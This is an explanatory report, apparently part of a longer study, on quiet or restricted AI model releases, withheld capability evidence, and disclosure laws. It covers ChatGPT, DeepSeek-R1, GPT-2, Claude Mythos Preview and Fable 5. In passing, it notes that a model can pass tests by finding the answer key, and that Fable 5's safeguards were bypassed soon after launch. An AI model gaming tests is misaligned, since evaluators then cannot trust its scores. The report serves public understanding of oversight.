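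The closest comparison for ChatGPT is the earlier models in the GPT-3.5 series. Developers' use of those models caused no publicly known emergency at Google, but the release of ChatGPT as a free website with a chat box did. Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* compared the product to Netscape Navigator, the 1990s web browser that introduced many people to an internet that already existed. A sudden jump in underlying ability cannot explain the difference in Google's reaction, though the comparison isn't a clean experiment, because OpenAI changed the price, the interface and the model's conversational training at the same time.

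ChatGPT would therefore have nearly passed a capability-based criterion, since models of similar strength were already on sale, but it badly failed the effect-based one. The formula in the invented example cannot produce this combination, because it makes the reaction proportional to the lead. Under that formula, a small lead can never cause a large reaction, however many people notice it.

### DeepSeek-R1

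DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in steps before answering, and anyone could download it for free. CNBC later reported, in a story carried by NBC Miami, that R1 had debuted with little fanfare.

Attention to R1 grew over about a week. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Sudden Fame Strains Its Systems and Draws Attacks* (2025) described people at the World Economic Forum in Davos mentioning the model as a reason for the United States to invest more in AI. Engineers on message boards compared its programming with that of leading American models, and R1 climbed a public leaderboard linked to the University of California, Berkeley. Wider interest then surged within about 36 hours, and DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's download chart.

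Fortune (2025) reported that on 27 January shares in the chip designer Nvidia fell 17%, cutting its market value by roughly $600 billion. Broadcom, another chip company, fell more than 19%, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than 3%.

Price was a large part of the shock. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman says DeepSeek’s R1 model ‘impressive’* (2025) reported that R1 was 20 to 50 times cheaper to use than OpenAI's o1, depending on the task. A month earlier, DeepSeek had said that training its V3 model took less than $6 million of computing power, on chips less capable than the best available. Investors had valued American firms on the assumption that leading models required enormous spending. StratNews Global cited analysts who also pointed to already high share prices, the expectation that a few big companies would dominate, and the fact that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek.

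A fall in share prices is better evidence of surprise than of racing. Mowshowitz argued in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* that investors had misunderstood the economics, because people who want to run a cheap model buy more chips, including Nvidia's. He also thought that insiders trading ahead of Trump administration announcements might have caused part of the fall. Sherwood News' *One year after the DeepSeek freak, the AI industry has adjusted* noted that the market had recovered the whole loss and reached new highs.

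OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called DeepSeek's R1 impressive and said it was invigorating to have a new rival. According to Silicon UK's *OpenAI’s Altman Promises ‘Much Better’ Models After DeepSeek Reveal*, he also said that OpenAI would fast-track some of its releases. Chief executives rarely say in public that a competitor's model will make their own company move faster. He may have been reassuring investors, and we can't tell from his statement how many days OpenAI gained on its previous schedule.

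DeepSeek gave R1 little publicity but made it about as easy to examine as a model can be, and word spread as people tried it. The case shows that a modest announcement does little to keep a release quiet when access is open and the price is very low. A company that also restricted access might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Launches that stayed quiet

In May 2025, DeepSeek posted an upgraded R1 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, without an official announcement. The upgrade beat the original and came close to the best models from OpenAI and Google on several tests, but nothing like the January panic followed. Mowshowitz thought the new version was too small a step to change his view of DeepSeek much, and expected the company's next major model to be far more informative.

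DeepSeek's May upgrade to R1 is probably the best-documented recent case of a strong model receiving little attention after a plain release. It is weak evidence that the plain release caused the lack of attention, because DeepSeek had launched the original R1 almost as plainly and that model drew wide attention. The upgrade was less novel, since investors and rivals already knew by May that a Chinese company could build a cheap model of this kind.

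The launch of DeepSeek-V4 in April 2026 supports this explanation with a contrasting case. People had waited a long time for V4, so its launch drew attention, but Deccan Herald described a muted reaction in markets that had grown used to such releases. An analyst in a CNBC report republished by Vietnam Star had already said that the market regarded DeepSeek's 2025 updates as "continuation and consolidation rather than a new shockwave".

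Successful cases of downplaying are also harder to find than failures. ChatGPT and R1 are famous as quiet launches because they later drew wide attention, and reporters went back to ask how they had begun. If a company quietly released a strong model and few people noticed, few would have written about it, so the published record probably understates how often a modest announcement works. Even in a known case like GPT-4.5, the effect of the modest labels is hard to judge because there was no launch without them for comparison.

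The documented cases suggest that a modest announcement is most likely to avoid alarm when a company updates a familiar product, at a familiar price, for existing users. Such an update can still contain a large gain in ability. A company that wanted to use up its lead without alarming anyone could divide the gain into several minor versions and announce each one plainly. It would have much less control over the reaction to a cheap, easy-to-use product of a kind the public had never tried.

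## Enterprise-only and staged releases

ChatGPT and R1 drew attention despite their plain announcements because so many people could try them. A company can limit how many people try a model by selling it only to selected businesses or partners (restricted access) or by opening it to successively larger groups (a staged release).

Enterprise-only and staged releases are not reliably quiet, because a company controls who can use a model but not how much attention it gets. People are sometimes most interested in a model they can't use.

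| | Little attention | Much attention |
|---|---|---|
| Wide access | GPT-4.1 (2025) | Claude Fable 5 (2026) |
| Restricted access, or none | Claude before ChatGPT (2022) | GPT-2 (2019), Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* described it as significantly more capable than earlier releases, and the US government ordered restrictions on it within days. GPT-4.1 is a less certain example. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI released it without a system card because, OpenAI said, it was not a "frontier" model. Critics noticed the release, but they objected to the missing system card, not the model's capabilities.

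A company can also keep a model entirely to itself. Anthropic disclosed one such model in a risk report in August 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes it as for internal use only, although it was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", the more restricted counterpart of Fable 5. Few people outside the field are likely to have heard of the model.

Rivals in the invented example react to the share of a company's lead that they can see. Restricting access reduces that share only if the company also says little about what the model can do.

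### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company's announcement, came with sample passages, a technical paper, a table of record scores and a much smaller version of the model. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, fearing that people would use the model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It called this an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

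The decision annoyed many researchers. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, posted on fast.ai the next day, set out a case for release but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, defended the decision and argued that the field could not progress sustainably without considering misuse.

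When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it implied that the model was strong enough to be dangerous. Journalists could repeat this claim, but outsiders had no way to test it. Any company that withholds a model over fears of misuse implies the same thing, even if it doesn't want attention.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, giving everyone successively larger versions of the model. These had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. Only research partners could study the full model, which had 1.5 billion, so the public was testing weaker models than the one that worried OpenAI. In a staged release today, a company usually admits users in groups instead. The first group then tests the full model, but the group is small.

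The delay produced some useful research. According to OpenAI's six-month review, 72% of one group of readers in a Cornell study found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Programs for detecting machine-written text reached accuracy in the low to mid-90s percent, but OpenAI thought a usable detector would need at least 99.9%.

Other groups replicated GPT-2 without waiting for its full release. OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them, and *How to Share Dangerous AI* described a replication by two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling. This was possible partly because the method was public. OpenAI had said in its announcement that GPT-2 was its predecessor made more than ten times larger.

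Yet when OpenAI published its review in August, nobody had publicly released a model of the full size. The Brown students released theirs days later, and OpenAI released its own in November. By the time of the review, Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had followed OpenAI's example and staged their own releases. Someone applying the effect-based criterion would have to weigh these groups against the ones that replicated the model. It is also unclear how much of the replication was caused by OpenAI's decision to withhold the model, because OpenAI published the paper and samples at the same time, and those would have attracted imitators anyway.

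### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic attracted far less attention in 2022 by not announcing its model. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reported that Amodei explained the decision on a podcast. He said the company had feared starting an arms race, that waiting had been "very commercially expensive" because Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI, and that "probably the world gained a few months".

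In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner interpreted the delay as a costly signal, in *Decoding Intentions*, a study for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. A costly signal is a statement or action for which the sender pays a price if it backs down, which gives other people a reason to believe it. The study distinguishes signals by how the sender pays:

- by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break ("tying hands");
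- at the start, with no prospect of recovering the money ("sunk costs");
- in the future, as the commitment continues ("installment costs");
- at the start, but with a chance of earning the money back ("reducible costs").

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classified the delay of Claude's release as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up revenue that it could not expect to recover. They thought the company had shown that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and the passage reportedly angered Altman.

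The argument has some force, since forgone revenue is harder to fake than a modest announcement. But the delay could only signal restraint to people who knew about it, and in 2022 hardly anyone outside Anthropic knew that there was a model to hold back. At that point the delay could avoid alarming rivals but could not reassure them. It became a signal only when Anthropic described it in March 2023. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* advises that the choice includes how to reveal an ability and through which channels, as well as whether to "conceal or reveal" it. Anthropic had no easy channel in 2022, because telling OpenAI about Claude to show restraint might have started the race that Anthropic wanted to prevent.

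A commenter in the 2023 online discussion of Anthropic's *Core views* believed that word of Claude's abilities had reached OpenAI employees. The commenter's best guess, at only about 30% confidence, was that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If so, Claude helped bring about the launch that Anthropic was trying to avoid by waiting, even though the public could not use the model.

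The commenter offered no document or named witness. Altman reportedly did want to beat a competitor to market, which fits the hypothesis, but he could have wanted that without having heard anything about Claude. Amodei's "few months" is just as hard to check. It assumes that Claude would have caused the same excitement as ChatGPT, and that holding it back did nothing to hurry OpenAI. He is also describing his own company's sacrifice more than three years afterwards. ("Whether quiet releases slow competitors down" considers how often leaks defeat secrecy.)

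### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not make the model generally available, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, Anthropic gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

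Anthropic published a great deal of evidence about Mythos Preview's capabilities. *The Deferral Trap* notes that a 244-page system card is odd for a model that the company did not intend to release to the public. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

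Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the decision not to release the model generally did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had judged that catastrophic risks remained low even though the model was significantly more capable than its predecessor, so its written rules would have allowed a general release. It had also held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use an early version widely from 24 February, six weeks before it officially announced the model.

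In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz called Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that a developer had at first withheld from the public entirely. He thought OpenAI had acted on a general precaution in 2019, whereas Anthropic feared that anyone with a credit card could use Mythos to attack almost any software. heise online's *After Anthropic Mythos* reported that the model had caused a stir in the highest circles of the US government. The launch was loud by ordinary standards, although only about fifty organisations could use the model.

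### How competitors responded

OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April, a week after Mythos Preview. The model was a version of GPT-5.4 adapted for security work. It refused fewer legitimate requests and could analyse compiled software without the source code. At the same time, OpenAI expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which verifies the identity of security workers, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

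The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* described the move as a direct response to Project Glasswing, and Willison (2026) called the model "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos". OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) did not mention Anthropic, but it objected to any attempt to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads like a criticism of Anthropic's short list of partners.

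The timing suggests that OpenAI was reacting to Anthropic but does not prove it. OpenAI had started Trusted Access for Cyber in February, and Codex Security, its tool for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, had entered private testing about six months before the April announcement. GPT-5.4-Cyber was a variant of an existing model. OpenAI said it was preparing for stronger models due in the next few months, which would have been a reason to expand the programme whatever Anthropic did. OpenAI may have moved up only the announcement, or nothing at all. An outsider would need OpenAI's schedule from before 7 April to show that Mythos Preview had sped up OpenAI's work.

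Even a confirmed reaction would not settle whether the effect-based criterion was met. Starting to train a stronger general model sooner would clearly move the frontier, but releasing a specialised version of an existing model a few weeks early might not. No public evidence about April shows that OpenAI started training such a model sooner.

Other competitors, including some of Anthropic's most important ones, had less need to guess. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all develop AI models and were Glasswing partners, so some of their staff could use Mythos Preview directly while most of the world could not. Anthropic's terms limited that use to security work, but a rival can learn that a model is good after trying it briefly.

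Some companies may also have copied the restriction. CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026), a notice about a TIME article, cites GPT-Rosalind and Mythos as examples of leading companies increasingly limiting access to their most capable models because of risks in cybersecurity and biological research. As with GPT-2, a well-publicized restriction may spread caution as well as alarm. The companies may instead have developed models with the same dangerous abilities at about the same time.

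### Reading a motive from a rollout

By September, AI companies commonly restricted initial access to their strongest models. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its risk policy. On 3 September it began offering the model to a limited set of organisations, and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days. It reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, according to Business Today.

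Companies say they impose most of these restrictions to prevent misuse, especially by hackers. The rollout alone cannot confirm this, because a company would also begin with a few vetted customers if it were short of computing power and wanted to serve its best-paying customers first, or if it wanted to stop competitors from training their own models on its model's answers.

Commentators have suggested all of these motives in Anthropic's case. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* praised the decision on Mythos Preview but noted that delaying general release would also slow copying by rivals. TPI Media Group reported that sceptics saw awe of the model as useful publicity, at a time when the company was rumoured to be preparing to go public. Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, accused it of "fear-based marketing", according to index.vn, a minor news site. Stratechery's *Anthropic's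 Safety Superpower* supposed that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety reasons, and observed that the resulting policies keep benefiting its business.

Fable 5 is an unusually direct example of this overlap. At launch, Anthropic said it would make the model less useful to people trying to build competing frontier models, because it was concerned about accelerating other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Concern about racing and a wish to hinder competitors would both lead a company to this rule. The rule was also quiet at first. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic and did not plan to tell users when it applied, so affected customers would have received worse answers without knowing why. After criticism, Anthropic agreed to pass such requests openly to an older model.

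A staged release may also reflect a government request that the public never sees, which makes the release harder to interpret. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati, in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*, reported that officials had security concerns about GPT-5.6. The order affecting Anthropic, however, was public. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that a directive of 12 June barred everyone who was not a US national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after which Anthropic suspended both models for all users. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later.

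How a company acts while a release is restricted is more informative than the restriction itself. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Toner made a related point about OpenAI's August 2026 pause, arguing that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. Anthropic had said in April that before wider release it needed safeguards that detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Two months later it released Fable 5 with such safeguards, which was consistent with its stated reason. Someone found a way around them almost immediately. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Whether Anthropic had waited long enough depends on how serious the bypass was, and the two sides disagreed about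 that.

### What restricted access costs

Fifty organisations will find fewer of a model's failures than millions of users will, and they will use it for a narrower range of work. Glasswing's partners could use Mythos Preview only for security, so they would have had little chance to learn how it behaves when it gives medical advice or talks to a distressed teenager. Anthropic tested ordinary conversations and published the results in an appendix, but it chose the tests itself.

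The bypass of Fable 5 is an imperfect example of how wide release can expose weaknesses. People could not attack the public safeguards until Anthropic released them, and the weakness came to light within days. But Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner, apparently reported it. A capable partner with early access to the same safeguards might have found the weakness before launch.

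Restricted releases also limit independent testing, because people without access cannot rerun benchmarks on the model. They have to rely on the developer and on testers it has chosen. OpenAI had four research partners for GPT-2. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government organisations. This is better than relying on its own staff, but Anthropic still chose the groups.

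Anthropic made its security claims partly checkable. It published technical details of some flaws that developers had already repaired. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the full description of the flaw. The string doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the company had written the description by April. These disclosures can show that a flaw was real and that Anthropic knew about it, but not whether the model found it without human help or how many failed attempts came first.

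The partners also gain an advantage because they can repair their products before attackers get comparable tools, and their engineers learn to work with a stronger model months before other companies' engineers do. *Reason* called Project Glasswing a cartel and warned that large companies might use the language of safety to exclude smaller ones, although its writer thought informal coordination might still be the best option for a time. The 12 June directive excluded a different group, security workers in allied countries who defend many of the same systems.

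### What it buys

The strongest case for restricted access is that it gives defenders time. A software flaw is most dangerous after attackers can find it and before users install a repair. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers and defenders would have started searching on the same day. Defenders would have been at a disadvantage because they have to close every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Anthropic said developers had already repaired the OpenBSD, video-processing and Linux flaws it described in its announcement.

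Restricting access also reduces the number of people who could misuse a model and makes each one easier to trace. A company can investigate fifty customers, bind them by contract and cut off any that break the terms, which would be far harder with millions of anonymous accounts. A product that consumers cannot use also does not top the download charts or lead a rival's customers to ask for an equivalent. A company that sold a strong model to businesses without announcing it could avoid much of the excitement that followed ChatGPT. The publicity around Mythos Preview does not contradict this, because Anthropic chose to publish its results.

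These benefits do not require a permanent list of favoured customers. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access that security teams can apply for, and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. Access under the program depends more on verification than on invitation, as it did in the arrangement that OpenAI contrasted with Glasswing in April.

The time defenders gain from a restricted release depends partly on when competitors release similar models. Suppose partners have 1,000 serious flaws to repair and can fix 200 a month, and a rival will release an equally capable model to the public after five months. The partners would finish just in time. If publicity about the restricted model leads the rival to release a month earlier, 200 flaws will still be open when attackers get access to the rival's model. A developer that restricts a model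 to help defenders therefore has a good reason to keep quiet about it, but defenders outside the programme are then less likely to learn that they have urgent repairs to make.

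## Capability results kept from the public

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview but published a great deal about it. A company can also sell a model to anyone while publishing little capability evidence, meaning benchmark scores, evaluation reports, demonstrations and other information that shows what a model can do. Or it can keep both the model and the evidence to itself, and not even disclose that the model exists.

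### What outsiders get wrong

Missing benchmark scores matter least for a model on sale, because outsiders can run most public benchmarks themselves. But they cannot easily repeat tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic ran some of its biological weapons tests for Mythos 5 on a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests. An outsider who asks the public model the same questions gets a refusal and learns little about what it could do without its safeguards.

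A transcript is the full record of what a model did during a test. A score without transcripts can be misleadingly low if the model failed tasks because one of its tools was broken, or misleadingly high if it passed tasks by finding the answer key.

Developers also learn how to get the best performance from a model, for example by adding scaffolding, software that lets it run code and check its work. Suppose a model solves 35% of a set of programming tasks when asked directly and 60% with good scaffolding. If the developer keeps the scaffolding private, outsiders may measure 35% and rank the model below a rival that scores 45%.

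Outsiders are least able to judge a model they have never heard of. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, expected companies to train a large model, never release it, and use it to train the cheaper models they sell. Customers who judge such a company by its products will underestimate its capabilities. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected AI labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected public release. Participants also said secrecy might fail for reasons including commercial pressure, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities.

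### ARC Evals and Auto-GPT

Independent testers sometimes withhold results too. In 2023 ARC Evals, an AI testing group now called METR, published a paper on whether language models could carry out realistic tasks on their own. The group had built agents by adding scaffolding to existing models, but the paper left out the complete transcripts of the agents' runs and the group's more detailed account of their strengths and weaknesses.

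ARC Evals explained that its research might make dangerous agents easier to build, and it had a real case in mind. OpenAI had described an earlier ARC Evals test in the GPT-4 system card to inform people about a risk. Toran Bruce Richards said that reading this description had inspired him to create Auto-GPT, a free program released in spring 2023 that makes GPT-4 break a goal into steps and work through them with little human help.

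The case is weakened by ARC Evals' view that a similar project would probably have appeared soon anyway, partly because LangChain, another toolkit for building software around language models, had been developed earlier and independently. The description may have inspired Richards without being necessary for his work.

ARC Evals withheld the details even though its best guess was that publishing more would on balance have reduced risk, and that most of the people affected would have approved. It referred readers to an essay by Paul Christiano, who founded its parent organisation, for the reasons behind this view (see "What the public and governments lose when releases are quiet"). But some reviewers of a draft had significant concerns. Because there was no consensus and little public discussion, and its analysis was at an early stage, the group chose caution and said it might publish the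 material later.

ARC Evals invited researchers working on safety evaluations to ask for more access, and it planned to share some unpublished material with AI labs and policymakers. This is a sensible way to warn the people who can fix a problem, but it does little to prevent racing, because the labs are the competitors whose speed the effect-based criterion measures. The redactions mainly kept the details from hobbyists, journalists and academics in other fields.

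### Late and missing system cards

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 without a system card. It said the model scored no higher than "medium" in any category of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI had promised in the framework to publish a scorecard with a rating for each category, but it did not do so at launch. In late July it added a short scorecard that gave only an overall rating. The system card, published in August, showed that persuasion was the only category rated medium. For almost three months, readers could not tell whether the rating referred to persuasion, cyberattacks or biological weapons. The missing ratings were not alarming, so the delay looks more like carelessness than concealment, but nobody outside OpenAI could have known that in June.

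In 2025, other developers published system cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March as an experimental model and published a short model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. A label such as "experimental" or "not frontier" can therefore give a company a reason to publish less about a model.

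Anthropic published its 319-page system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on launch day in June 2026. A card of that length can disclose important information without many people noticing it. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the programmer Willison (2026) credited another reader, Jonathon Ready, with drawing attention to a passage about limits on what Fable 5 would do.

Outsiders also had less evidence from the US government that month. According to the Center for AI Safety, administration officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its evaluations. Those evaluations had given outsiders a source of information other than the developers.

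### Fable 5's invisible limits

The passage that Ready noticed described how Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective at certain kinds of frontier AI development, such as building pretraining systems, setting up training across many machines, and designing AI chips. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quoted the methods. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal signals while it ran, or apply light extra training that changes only a small part of the model. Anthropic expected the affected requests to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These would presumably include many of those best able to judge how good the model was at AI research.

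Anthropic justified the limits by the risk of accelerating less careful developers, though it was uncertain how severe that risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic argued that relying on the terms alone would mostly help the developers most willing to break them. Under the effect-based criterion, Anthropic would get credit for any delay the limits caused its competitors, although the limits did not slow its own work.

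Critics objected to the restriction as well as its secrecy. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, joked that the model would become "a bit dumb" when people needed help with the AI side of Alzheimer's research, and argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had said the limits were narrow and would not affect most AI research. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who tried the model, found it much better than almost any other public model he had used. His experience fits what Anthropic had said, and it also suggests that ordinary testing could easily have missed the limits.

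WinBuzzer (2026) reported that researchers also objected that hidden degradation could distort evaluations. Suppose an evaluator gives the model 200 programming tasks, 50 of which involve training large models. Without limits the model would solve 80% of both kinds, but the hidden limits reduce its success on the 50 to 40%. It then solves 120 + 20 = 140 tasks, so the evaluator reports 70%. The evaluator would also conclude that the model is poor at AI development, the ability people most want to measure when predicting how fast AI will improve. With visible limits, the evaluator would report 80% on 150 tasks and record that the model's developer had blocked the other 50.

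Rivals' engineers testing the model could mistake hidden limits for a lack of ability, so the model might look less threatening than it is. Anthropic had disclosed that the limits existed, so a careful evaluator would have known to distrust results in this area, but not which ones.

Anthropic changed the policy within two days of the launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust enough takes time. An invisible safeguard could be aimed more narrowly and would let the company launch sooner, with few false alarms. Anthropic called its choice of the invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests now go openly to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and developers using Fable 5 through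 its API get a refusal with a reason. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

The new safeguards are less precise. Anthropic acknowledged in the revised system card that it had prioritized robustness and coverage to launch quickly, and would work on precision later. It also replaced the card's original description of the limits and recorded the replacement in a changelog. Readers of the current card can learn that the policy changed, but they have to look elsewhere, such as Willison's and Mowshowitz's posts, for the original wording.

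When limits are visible, evaluators know which results are missing but still cannot get them. An outsider who tests Fable 5 on building a pretraining system now knows that they are testing Opus 4.8 instead. The evidence about the underlying model comes from Anthropic and from testers it has chosen. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones, and said that METR's testing had reached consistent conclusions.

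### How far internal models are ahead

Outsiders can underestimate a company much more if they cannot use its best model at all. No public series of measurements shows how large the gap is between companies' internal and public models. The available evidence is a few dated cases and some informed guesses.

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders compared working at a leading AI company with being able to see the future. Buck's median guess was that inside information would be as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months ahead. This was close to the median view of the company employees he had asked, though he wished someone would do a proper survey.

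The estimate covers more than model capabilities. Buck thought the most important inside information was how companies train models to behave safely, followed by what the models can do. He has friends at the companies and hears rumours early, so a member of the public, or an official without such contacts, is probably further behind than he is.

| Model | When the company had it | When it released or announced it | Gap |
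|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Pretraining finished about August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | An early version by November 2023 | September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Wide use by staff from 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |

These gaps are not strictly comparable because they start at different points. GPT-4's starts when the main stage of training ended, o1's when a version is known to have existed, and Mythos's when Anthropic opened the model to its staff. Anthropic had Mythos Preview in some form before then, so six weeks is a minimum, as Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues also say in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Still, Buck and Anders thought that competition had shortened the delays, and that OpenAI could probably no longer hold back a leading model for seven months.

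The public could read Anthropic's test results for Mythos Preview six weeks after the company's staff got access to it, but could not use a comparable model until Fable 5 came out on 9 June, nine weeks later. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported a mean fourfold increase in its staff's productivity from Mythos Preview. Anthropic produced this figure about its own staff, but even a much smaller gain over those 15 weeks would have been a useful head start.

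Buck and Anders expected the gap to shrink in the near term and perhaps to widen later. If a company's AI systems sped up its research enough to put it clearly ahead, it would face less commercial pressure to release them. Releases might slow and insiders might gossip less, leaving outsiders with the least information at the most important time. Companies may also sell more finished applications, which reveal less about the models inside them.

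METR has had the best outside view of internal models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR's first Frontier Risk Report drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on private information about how the companies used them. METR set out to assess catastrophic risks, and its account gives no figure for how far ahead of public models these were. For risks from models with aims of their own, METR argued that periodically assessing a whole company was much more promising than assessing one model when it is released. A periodic assessment can include models that the company never releases.

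METR could do this work only because the companies gave it access. METR's web page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since 2023 and labels 12 of them as partnerships with developers. METR did the other three without company involvement, on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, which anyone can download. The page also lists a second risk assessment exercise, from August to October 2026.

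### What the law requires

Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require some disclosure. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines whether these laws cover models that a company uses only internally. The table lists the main duties of the largest developers.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
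| On release | Public report on the model | Public report on the model | Detailed report to regulators |
| During internal use | Confidential risk summary to the state each quarter | Confidential risk summary to the state each quarter | General safety framework; further duties untested |
| After a serious incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report at any stage of the model's life |

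California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to post a report on their website before they make a new frontier model available to third parties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). Large developers must include summaries and results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. ZwillGen, a law firm, noted that a system card can satisfy these duties and that developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A large developer that launched a frontier model in California today and published its system card three months late, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would probably break the law.

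The duty applies when any third party gets access, so a company cannot avoid it by selling to only a few businesses. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners, it made the model available to third parties in the ordinary sense, even though the public could not use it. The law therefore discourages unreported restricted releases, but a company can still postpone the public report, or avoid publishing anything about a particular model, by keeping the model internal.

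California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, part of SB 53, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. Kwon and Casper pointed out that officials do not receive the underlying test data and that the law gives them no independent way to verify what a company writes. Large developers must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law does not define the word.

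The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) sets nearly identical rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must also register with the state, which identifies the companies the law covers but not the models they have. New York also exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from public disclosure, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. From 2028 the state will publish an annual report with anonymous, combined information about incidents.

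According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York now uses revenue instead of computing power to decide which companies count as large developers. A secretive, well-funded company that built a very strong model and sold almost nothing might therefore escape the extra duties, including the quarterly summaries.

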